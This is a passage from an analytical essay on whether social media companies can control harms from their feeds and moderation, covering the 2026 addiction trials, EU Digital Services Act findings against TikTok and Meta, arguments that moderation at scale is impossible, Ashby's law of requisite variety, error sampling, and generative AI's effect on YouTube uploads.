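If they are right about the size of the effect, their letter strengthens the case that Facebook was unwilling to do better, because it would mean the company had a way to cut untrustworthy news by about a quarter and mostly stopped using it. Jackson goes further and argues that Meta could solve the problem of untrustworthy information by optimising for news quality, but a reduction of a quarter is well short of a solution.

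### Evidence from the trials over harm to young users

More recent evidence comes from US lawsuits about what platforms do to children. On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury decided the first of more than 1,500 similar cases to go to trial. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman named Kaley, accused Meta and YouTube of getting her addicted to their platforms as a child and damaging her mental health. *Meta and YouTube found liable in social media addiction trial* (Duffy, 2026) reports that the jury found both companies had designed their platforms negligently, knew the design was dangerous, failed to warn of the risks and caused her substantial harm.

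The jury awarded Kaley $6 million, half of it as punishment, and held Meta responsible for 70%, according to KIOS's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). Both companies said they would appeal. In June, a judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026).

Reports differ on whether the jury also found intent. The lawsuit alleged that the companies addicted Kaley on purpose, and KIOS reports that the jury agreed they had deliberately built addictive apps. But negligence does not require intent, and Duffy does not list intent among the findings. The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for breaking consumer protection law and failing to protect children from sexual predators. Those findings are little evidence of how Meta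 ranks posts.

The internal documents behind these cases are evidence, not findings. According to Hindustan Times' *Meta, YouTube negligence*, Kaley's lawyers showed the jury a Meta document that read, "If we wanna win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens." Other documents had been public since 2021, when former employee Frances Haugen leaked them. According to a 2019 presentation, Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Company researchers also wrote that teenagers described their use in "an addict's narrative", because they wanted to spend less time on the app but could not stop.

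Much of this research relied on teenagers' reports about themselves, so it cannot establish that Instagram caused their problems, but it does show that Meta had reason to suspect harm. In 2021, the head of Instagram, Adam Mosseri, said that research suggested the app's effects on teenagers' mental health were "quite small". After the verdict, James Steyer, who runs the campaign group Common Sense Media, alleged that the companies had buried their own research.

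If the verdict survives the appeals, it will mean that the companies knew enough to foresee this kind of harm to one young user, but it will not show that they had tested and rejected a safer design. But the trial focused on features such as autoplay and endless scrolling, which a company can plainly switch off. Meta and YouTube denied that their platforms could be addictive and pointed to the parental controls and restrictions for teenagers they had added, rather than relying on a defence that they were unable to change those features.

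### Why profit may be only part of the answer

Arvind Narayanan accepts that money is one reason companies have not done more. In his Knight First Amendment Institute essay, he writes that platforms deliberately design feeds to work on users' automatic reactions and treat moments of reflection as a problem to solve. But he thinks bad publicity has hurt the companies, and that people inside them have tried to do better. He gives several reasons besides money why those efforts stay small.

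Two of these reasons are the beliefs that a ranking should be neutral and that the algorithm knows best, which explain why engineers have so few settings. Engineers may demote many things, but they have no theory of what should do well, and they apply the same optimisation to news, health advice and entertainment. The two beliefs support each other. If the ranking follows the data, engineers do not need an opinion about what people should see, and if engineers do not interfere, the data seem a cleaner record of what users want. Even for the "bad for the world" classifier, Facebook asked users what was bad instead of deciding for itself.

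Companies have good reasons to be neutral, since they already face accusations of bias from all sides. But a neutral rule does not produce an equal result. Narayanan cites research in which the top 1% of authors on Twitter received 80% of all views of tweets. A content-neutral system also rewards whoever is best at attracting clicks. Companies that appear neutral may also be acting partly out of fear. The January 6th Select Committee's draft describes how senior Facebook executives intervened to protect right-wing publishers from demotion after fact-checkers had repeatedly found against them.

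Companies also fail to do better because A/B tests miss collective harm. Narayanan's examples include damage to institutions such as science and journalism, which have their own standards of quality. If a feed rewards an exciting but weak study over a careful one, scientists may gradually change how they work. Measurement can therefore distort a decision even if everyone means well. With the "bad for the world" classifier, the company could count the lost sessions but could only guess at any benefit to public debate.

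Competition makes such decisions harder. Suppose two apps each get 60 minutes a day from the same users, and an app that demotes harmful posts more strongly loses 5 minutes, 4 of which go to its rival (all invented figures). If one app acts alone, it falls to 55 minutes and its rival rises to 64, but if both act, each gets 59. A company might therefore refuse to make a change alone, even if it would lose little when its rivals had to make the change too. Companies do sometimes accept a loss, though. Facebook changed its ranking weights in 2018 even though Zuckerberg expected people to spend less time on the site as a result.

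Most of these reasons explain why companies choose as they do but don't show that they have no choice. An engineer can give up neutrality, and a firm under competitive pressure can still change its feed if it accepts some disadvantage. Companies are truly unable to do better only on harms that nobody can measure, because a company can't adjust its systems to reduce an effect it can't detect.

Facebook's treatment of political content in 2021 is better evidence of inability. Narayanan, citing the Wall Street Journal, notes that the company made a drastic attempt that year to demote all political content. This unexpectedly suppressed high-quality news more than low-quality news, and misinformation rose. Facebook was willing to intervene strongly but still got an effect it did not want. However, the study of reactions to 40 news organisations' posts found that, over a longer period, reactions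 to low-quality outlets' posts fell the most, so the failure may have been temporary or may depend on how one measures it.

### What EU law assumes

The EU's Digital Services Act is based on the assumption that large platforms can do better. Article 34 requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess, at least once a year, the serious risks that arise from their design and algorithms. These include risks to elections, children and mental health. Under Article 35, they must take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks, which may include changing their recommender systems. A company subject to these rules could not lawfully refuse to study such a risk in the EU on the grounds that the study might create pressure to act.

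Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in February 2026 that the law makes platforms responsible for their effects on users (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). Responsibility for these effects presupposes some control over them, and platforms find them the hardest thing to control. But the law only requires companies to take suitable measures, not to eliminate every harm.

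The Commission has mostly applied these duties to what it calls addictive design. Isola (2026), in *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under the DSA*, notes that the term still has no precise definition and argues that it describes a whole service, in which endless scrolling, notifications and personalised recommendations work together to keep people using it. In February 2026, the Commission also opened proceedings against the online shop Shein, partly over the points and similar rewards it gives users.

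The main cases on recommender design concern TikTok and Meta. On 6 February 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design breached the DSA. It suggested that TikTok disable endless scrolling over time, introduce effective breaks, including at night, and adapt its recommender. TikTok called the findings "categorically false" and said it would challenge them.

In July, the Commission reached a similar preliminary finding about Facebook and Instagram. *Facebook and Instagram's 'addictive design' may violate European law, EU Commission finds* (Duffy, 2026) reports that the Commission accused Meta of disregarding information about how much time teenagers spend on its apps at night. The Commission also found that users could easily dismiss Meta's reminders to take a break. Meta replied that parents could block access to Instagram at night and limit daily use to 15 minutes.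 When American researchers had criticised the same reminders a month earlier, Meta described the design as a choice, saying that the reminders worked as intended because it wanted young people to decide for themselves.

The third finding deals most directly with recommendations. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, the European Commission objects to the "rabbit hole effect" of TikTok's recommender system. Euronews reported the finding on 6 November in *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). All three findings are preliminary, and the companies can contest them before the Commission makes a final decision, which has taken a year or more in earlier cases, according to Isola. A company that loses may have to pay up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue. X was fined about £104 million under the DSA in December 2025, but that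 decision did not concern its recommender.

Some of the changes the Commission wants have more certain results than others. TikTok can turn off endless scrolling, so if it refused, it would be unwilling, not unable. It is unclear whether people would then use the app less compulsively. When a Chinese video platform added bedtime reminders to its feed, people stayed up later. TikTok would therefore have to test night-time breaks on some users for long enough to find out whether they worked.

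## The argument that information flows have outgrown control

On one view it hardly matters whether platform companies are willing to do better, because users now publish more than any company could control. Set out in full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Users publish more than people can review, and the amount keeps growing.
2. Companies therefore have to let software make most of the decisions.
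3. Across so many decisions, even a small error rate produces a very large number of errors.
4. Staff can check too few decisions to find the errors and correct the system.
5. The flow of information has therefore outgrown the companies' control.

### Who has argued this

Few writers defend the whole argument. Carpenter came close to doing so after Facebook's long-running demotion fault became public in 2022, calling the platform an "uncontrollable beast" that neither artificial intelligence nor human moderators could tame. He wanted competition or antitrust action to make such companies smaller. But breaking up a company doesn't reduce how much people post. If ten companies each handled a tenth of Facebook's posts with the same error rate, the total number of mistakes would be the same. Smaller companies might still help, because each could adopt its own rules and users could choose between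 them.

Other writers make parts of the argument. Logic, a technology magazine, describes checking every item on a large platform as practically impossible, and quotes a policy manager at the photo site Flickr who found the scale "unfathomable". In *Will Artificial Intelligence Eat the Law?*, the law professor Tim Wu (2019) writes that software might make billions of decisions in the time a human court takes to decide one case, though he expects people and machines to share the work.

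Some critics dispute that scale makes automation necessary. Sylvain (2019), in *Recovering Tech's Humanity*, objects that Wu treats automation as inevitable and so obscures the role of the managers who choose a platform's business design and algorithms. *Content moderation, AI, and the question of scale*, an article in Big Data & Society, notes that companies' size often serves as the justification for automating moderation, and questions whether they should automate it even if they could do so effectively. Both objections concern responsibility. A company that grew too large for people to review its posts made a choice, but it still has to moderate those posts somehow.

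The best-known version of this argument comes from Mike Masnick, who runs the technology blog Techdirt. Masnick (2019) claims in *Masnick's Impossibility Theorem* that moderation at scale "is impossible to do well". He named the claim after the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem about the unavoidable defects of voting systems, but he supports it with informal arguments rather than a formal proof.

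One reason is that people whose posts a platform removes will usually disagree with the removal, while a platform that removes nothing soon fills with spam and abuse. Another is that moderation depends on judgment and context. Moderation specialists at a conference spent an hour deciding eight cases and did not agree unanimously on any. Masnick's last reason is that platforms make so many decisions that even a low error rate produces many mistakes. If users upload 350 million photos to Facebook in a day and the company judges 99.9% of them correctly, it still makes 350,000 mistakes.

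Masnick writes that companies can do better and shouldn't give up, and he doesn't conclude that they have lost control. His standard for moderating "well" is very strict, because it requires decisions that large parts of the public will not resent. Courts fail that standard too, since most trials have a loser. An anonymous reader, commenting on the article, asked whether health inspectors should stop visiting restaurants because they don't catch every problem.

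Writers on AI also cite platforms as a warning, but Stuart Russell objects mainly to the goal that companies gave the software, not to the volume of content. A feed that maximised clicks would have the same fault with only a thousand posts to choose from, and hiring more reviewers would not correct it.

### Could people watch every video?

The claim that people cannot review everything is easiest to test on YouTube. Users uploaded more than 500 hours of video a minute in 2019, according to Tubefilter's *More Than 500 Hours Of Content Are Now Being Uploaded To YouTube* (2019). That is more than 720,000 hours a day. If each reviewer watched six hours a day, watching every video once would take more than 120,000 reviewers working every day, or more than 168,000 if each had two days off a week.

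By this measure, growth was slow. YouTube reported 400 hours a minute in 2015, so the figure rose by a quarter in four years, and a company can expand its staff by a quarter in that time. The marketing website Elite Content Marketer's *53 YouTube Statistics Marketers Need to Know in 2026* notes that YouTube last stated the 500-hour figure in February 2023 and has not revised it.

YouTube now reports the number of videos uploaded instead, an average of over 20 million a day, but not their total length. Cyprus Mail's *YouTube expected to reach 30 billion videos by early 2026* (2026) cites an estimate by the research firm Omdia that the whole library held 29 billion videos at the end of 2025, with a running time of 280,000 years, or about five minutes per video. At that length, a day's 20 million uploads would last 1.7 million hours, and watching them would take about 282,000 reviewers.

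That estimate is probably too high. More than 90% of new uploads are Shorts, which last three minutes at most. If the average Short lasts one minute and the average longer video ten (both invented figures), a day's uploads total about 633,000 hours, and 106,000 reviewers could watch them.

Allowing for days off, YouTube would need between 148,000 and 395,000 reviewers. If each cost $30,000 a year, the total would be between $4.4 billion and $11.8 billion a year. YouTube's revenue in 2025 was more than $60 billion, though it pays a large part of that to creators. Having people watch every video would therefore be very expensive but not impossible. It would also be a far larger effort than any platform is known to have made. Techdirt's *The Impossibility Of Content Moderation Extends To The People* mentions Facebook's much-publicised pledge, which was to double a safety and security staff of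 10,000.

Most of these reviewers would be watching videos that hardly anyone else sees. Omdia found that the top 1% of videos account for 91% of viewing time. If new uploads follow the same pattern, YouTube could cover most viewing by checking each day's 200,000 most popular uploads. Even if these averaged twenty minutes, about 11,000 reviewers could watch them all. YouTube can't tell at upload which videos will become popular, but its software could send each video to a reviewer once it reached a certain number of views. This would miss harm that needs only a small audience, such as a threat against one person.

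Having people review every video would not eliminate mistakes either. If reviewers judged 20 million videos a day with 95% accuracy, they would make a million wrong decisions a day. At that volume, even a low error rate produces many mistakes, whether people or software make the decisions.

### Speed and agreement

Platforms cannot make moderation fast enough by spending more on it. Facebook's first "Stop the Steal" group gained more than 360,000 members in less than a day. A company could hold every post until someone had checked it, but then it could not offer live video, and a conversation in the comments might take a week. If posts appear immediately, reviewers always check them after people have already seen them.

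Hiring more staff also doesn't help when they disagree about what a rule requires. In a reply to a reader, Masnick recalled that Facebook's first content policy employee had described its early policy as taking down whatever staff found "icky". That employee came to realise that this did not work at scale. Written rules help thousands of reviewers make consistent decisions, but they leave little room for context. Pluralistic's *A systemic (not individual) approach to content moderation* (2022) lists some results, such as platforms that removed history videos while trying to purge Holocaust denial, and anti-racist skinheads while trying to block racist ones. Ten times as many reviewers applying the same rules would probably make the same mistakes.

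A company can still control its individual decisions when members of the public disagree about them, because control only requires that the decisions follow the company's stated rules. Disagreement among its own reviewers is more serious, because if two trained reviewers read a rule differently and nobody settles which reading is right, the company can't tell which decision was wrong.

### Ashby's law of requisite variety

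Cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, offers a more abstract reason to think that companies cannot keep up. In the 1950s, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby formulated the law of requisite variety. It applies to any regulator, meaning anything meant to keep a result steady despite outside disturbances. If a regulator responds the same way to two different disturbances, it will get two different results. To keep the result constant, it therefore needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances. Billions of users can surely think of more ways to cause trouble than a company has ways to respond.

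Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the law in a fuller form:

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K.

V(D) is the variety of the disturbances, V(R) is the variety of the regulator's responses, and V(E) is the variety that remains in the result. K is buffering, which weakens disturbances before the regulator has to respond, as thick walls keep some of the cold out of a heated house. Variety can be measured as how many times 1 must be doubled to reach the number of possibilities, so 8 possibilities have a variety of 3.

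Suppose a platform faces 64 kinds of abuse, a variety of 6 bits, and has 8 kinds of response, a variety of 3 bits. Without buffering, the variety of the result is at least 6 − 3 = 3 bits, so at least 8 outcomes remain possible where the company wanted one. If buffering contributes 2 bits, the minimum falls to 1 bit, or two outcomes.

People often quote the law without K, but Principia Cybernetica warns that it does not always hold in that form. For example, a bacterium can only speed up or slow down its random movements, yet this is normally enough for it to find food and avoid poisons in a complicated environment. In *The Status of Requisite Variety*, Dewhurst (1991) calls the law "a limited tautology" and warns that people who treat it as a fact about the world may overlook other ways to build an effective controller.

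Even in its full form, the law is about how many kinds of disturbance there are, whereas the outpacing argument is mostly about how many posts there are. A million identical copies of a banned video need only one response, because one stored fingerprint matches them all.

Platforms also have plenty of responses, and two are enough if the only question is whether a post should stay up. Choosing between them is harder. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Knowledge* treats knowing which action suits which disturbance as a separate condition for regulation. A classifier that wrongly removes the cook's knife video could have left it up, and more kinds of penalty would not have helped it choose correctly.

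Most importantly, a platform company can reduce the disturbances themselves, whereas a thermostat can't change the weather. The company decides who may post, how often, and how far a post can spread. If it runs short of responses, it can increase K. Ashby also did not regard a system's size as a reason to give up regulating it. According to Psych Safety's *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, his 1956 book discusses systems that are too large for anyone to describe fully but that people must still regulate.

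### Judging the system instead of each decision

In *Governing Online Speech*, the legal scholar Evelyn Douek (2021) accepts most of the premises, including that getting every moderation decision right at this scale is impossible, but draws a different conclusion. In the last quarter of 2020, Facebook acted on over 105 million items, or more than 2.4 billion including spam and fake accounts. She argues that a moderation system should aim to get most decisions right and, when it errs, to make the kind of mistakes its designers prefer.

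Her example in *The Sunday Show*, an interview with Justin Hendrix (2022), comes from the start of the pandemic. Facebook had banned advertisements for masks, and in enforcing the ban it also took down content from volunteers who were making masks. Looser enforcement would have spared the volunteers but let through more advertisements, possibly for counterfeit masks. Facebook could not avoid both kinds of mistake at once, but it could choose which to make more often.

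Errors can also pile up without the error rate rising. If uploads double, a company can run its classifiers on twice as many computers. At a constant error rate it will make twice as many mistakes, but any given post is no more likely to be misjudged. PPC Land reports that YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, told Time magazine in December 2025 that AI made enforcement more precise and "able to cope with scale". Software can cope with the volume, but the wrongful terminations of those weeks raise doubts about its accuracy. Adding computers also doesn't expand human review of appeals, because twice as many mistakes need about twice as many people to correct them.

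Douek (2022) argues in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* that laws which give users ever more rights to individual review produce "accountability theatre". She wants lawmakers to look at the decisions companies make before any particular post comes up for review, such as how they design their systems.

Appeals are also a biased source of information. Douek told Hendrix that the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Facebook's decisions, had received 20 times as many appeals from people seeking to restore their own posts as from people seeking to remove someone else's. She sees no reason to think Facebook wrongly removes posts 20 times as often as it wrongly leaves them up. A company that learned only from appeals would therefore neglect the posts it had wrongly left up.

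Random samples avoid this bias, and they undermine the claim that staff can't check enough decisions to correct the system. Suppose reviewers check 1,000 randomly chosen removals a day, and about 9% are normally wrong, as on Facebook in mid-2026. They will find about 90 mistakes on a typical day, and rarely fewer than 70 or more than 110 by chance. If a bug then doubles the number of wrongful removals, about 165 of the 1,000 will be wrong, and staff will know within a day that something has changed. They can withdraw the latest model, raise a threshold, and see from the next day's sample whether this worked.

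The precision of a sample depends on its size and hardly at all on the total it comes from. By checking a thousand removals, a company can learn as much about 100 million removals as about one million. The flow can therefore grow a hundredfold without the company needing more people for this check.

Sampling is less efficient for finding rule-breaking posts that the software has missed, because they are rare. If 0.1% of posts break a rule, a random sample of 10,000 will contain about ten of them, but could easily contain five or fifteen. A sample of a million will contain about 1,000, give or take 60. Checking a million posts at half a minute each would take about 1,400 reviewers one working day. A large company can do that occasionally, but not for every rule in every language.

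An average can also hide a group that fares badly. Google's moderation of Maps was much less accurate in Maltese than in Greek, and Google could only see this because it had tested the languages separately. A sample also does nothing for most of the people who suffer a mistake. If a false link closes 50 YouTube channels among several million terminations, a daily sample will almost certainly contain none of them. Douek's approach is a good answer to the question of whether a company can control its error rate, but the owners of wrongly closed channels, such as an animator who has lost ten years of work, still need an appeal in which somebody considers the evidence.

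Outsiders also have to trust whoever checks moderation decisions. When a company checks a sample of its own decisions, it also decides what counts as a mistake. Dangerous Speech Project's *Content moderation needs auditing at scale starting with Israel and Palestine* argues that published rules alone do not show how moderation affects the people subject to them, and calls for audits of enforcement.

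### Making the flow smaller

An operator can also slow the flow of information by adding friction, which is anything that makes an action slightly slower or harder, such as asking users to confirm before they share. Douek's 2021 article lists limits on sharing and other kinds of friction among the alternatives to removal, and cites the messaging service WhatsApp, which tightened its forwarding limits in April 2020.

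A little friction can have a large effect because reshares build on one another. Suppose 1,000 people see a rumour and pass it on to 900 more, who pass it on to 810, and so on. The rumour eventually reaches 1,000 / (1 − 0.9) = 10,000 people. If a confirmation box reduces resharing by a fifth, the first 1,000 people pass the rumour on to only 720, and the total falls by almost two-thirds, to 1,000 / (1 − 0.72), or about 3,600. These figures are invented, and real chains of reshares are less regular.

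A limit on all sharing requires no classifier, so it can't misclassify a recipe as a threat. In Ashby's formula, it adds to K, but it slows flood warnings and accurate news along with everything else. Spammers can also get around a posting limit, such as ten videos a day per account, by opening more accounts.

Much of the flow of content that reviewers struggle with results from the companies' own buttons, notifications and upload rules, so companies partly choose how large it is. The main obstacle to reducing it is that a company loses activity, as Facebook did when its emergency limits slowed the growth of groups.

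China's rules go much further. Its Cybersecurity Law, which took effect in 2017, requires platforms to check users' real identities and stop banned material from spreading. Identity checks make throwaway accounts harder to open, and the risk of punishment gives companies a strong reason to remove anything that might be banned.

If a government punishes companies for the posts they miss but seldom for those they wrongly remove, the companies will tend to set low thresholds for removal and take down many more innocent posts. Under this tighter control, users lose their anonymity, as well as access to news and political criticism that would be lawful in many other countries. Outsiders struggle to measure how well the control works because a removed post usually leaves no public trace.

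Strict rules about output don't give a company control over effects, either. Bedtime reminders on a Chinese platform, which is subject to such rules, led people to stay up later.

### What generative AI has changed

Software that generates video, images and text has made posts much cheaper to produce. On an average day in December 2025, more than a million channels used YouTube's own AI creation tools, according to Elite Content Marketer, which cites figures from YouTube's parent company, Alphabet. If each channel had published one video made with the tools, those videos would have been about 5% of the day's 20 million uploads. The real share could be lower, because using a tool doesn't always lead to an upload, or higher, because some channels publish many videos a day and others use different companies' software.

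The YouTuber MoistCr1TiKaL complained in December 2025 that people could now make 30 seconds of "AI drivel" 40 times a day. The million channels can't typically upload at that rate, because together they would have uploaded 40 million videos a day, twice YouTube's total.

Total uploads seem to have risen quickly. According to Omdia's findings, as reported by Cyprus Mail, a quarter of all YouTube videos appear to date from the first ten months of 2025. That would be about 24 million a day, which fits YouTube's own figure, and would have enlarged the library by a third. Omdia attributes the surge to AI, Shorts and growth in India, without separating their effects. Because most of the new videos are short, the hours that reviewers would have to watch have probably grown much less than the number of videos.

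YouTube's labels do not measure the volume of synthetic video either. Since 2024, YouTube has labelled videos whose creators disclose that they used AI tools. It can also add a label itself, for instance when a video comes from its own generators or carries a digital record of how it was made. But creators don't have to disclose AI use in clearly unrealistic videos or for minor edits, and someone who wants to deceive viewers has a strong reason not to disclose it. Elite Content Marketer points out that YouTube has published no enforcement figures for its labels, even though fighting low-quality AI video is among its stated priorities for 2026.

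The labels therefore provide no evidence about whether detection is keeping up. Suppose, for illustration, that a fifth of YouTube's uploads were synthetic. A detector could then be as precise as one for spam, but if it wrongly flagged 1% of the genuine videos, the owners of 160,000 videos would have grounds to complain every day.

A company can enforce many of its rules without knowing whether a video is synthetic. A fraudulent investment offer breaks the same rule whether an actor or software reads it out. The video's origin matters when the rule is against the fakery itself, as with an invented speech by a real politician.

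Generative AI may cause more trouble through variety than through volume. A spammer who once sent out a million identical videos, which one fingerprint could stop, can now use software to make a million different versions. In Ashby's terms, this increases V(D), and it weakens platforms' easiest defence. Companies can respond by looking at how accounts behave instead of what they post. Douek describes this as a growing practice, which platforms first developed after the 2016 US election in response to Russian influence campaigns. Much of the material in those campaigns was unobjectionable in itself, but the accounts misrepresented who was behind them and worked together to promote certain posts. A million different videos would still look suspicious if the accounts posting them had all opened on the same day.

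The companies' estimates of how much rule-breaking material people see are the most relevant evidence on whether moderation as a whole has kept pace. In mid-2026, Meta described that amount as broadly stable, even though AI generators had become cheap and widely available over the previous several years. Its removals had also become somewhat more accurate. This counts against the idea that synthetic posts have already overwhelmed its systems. But the estimates depend on reviewers recognising fabricated material. If a reviewer mistakes an invented speech for a real one, Meta counts the video as harmless and the estimate stays low.
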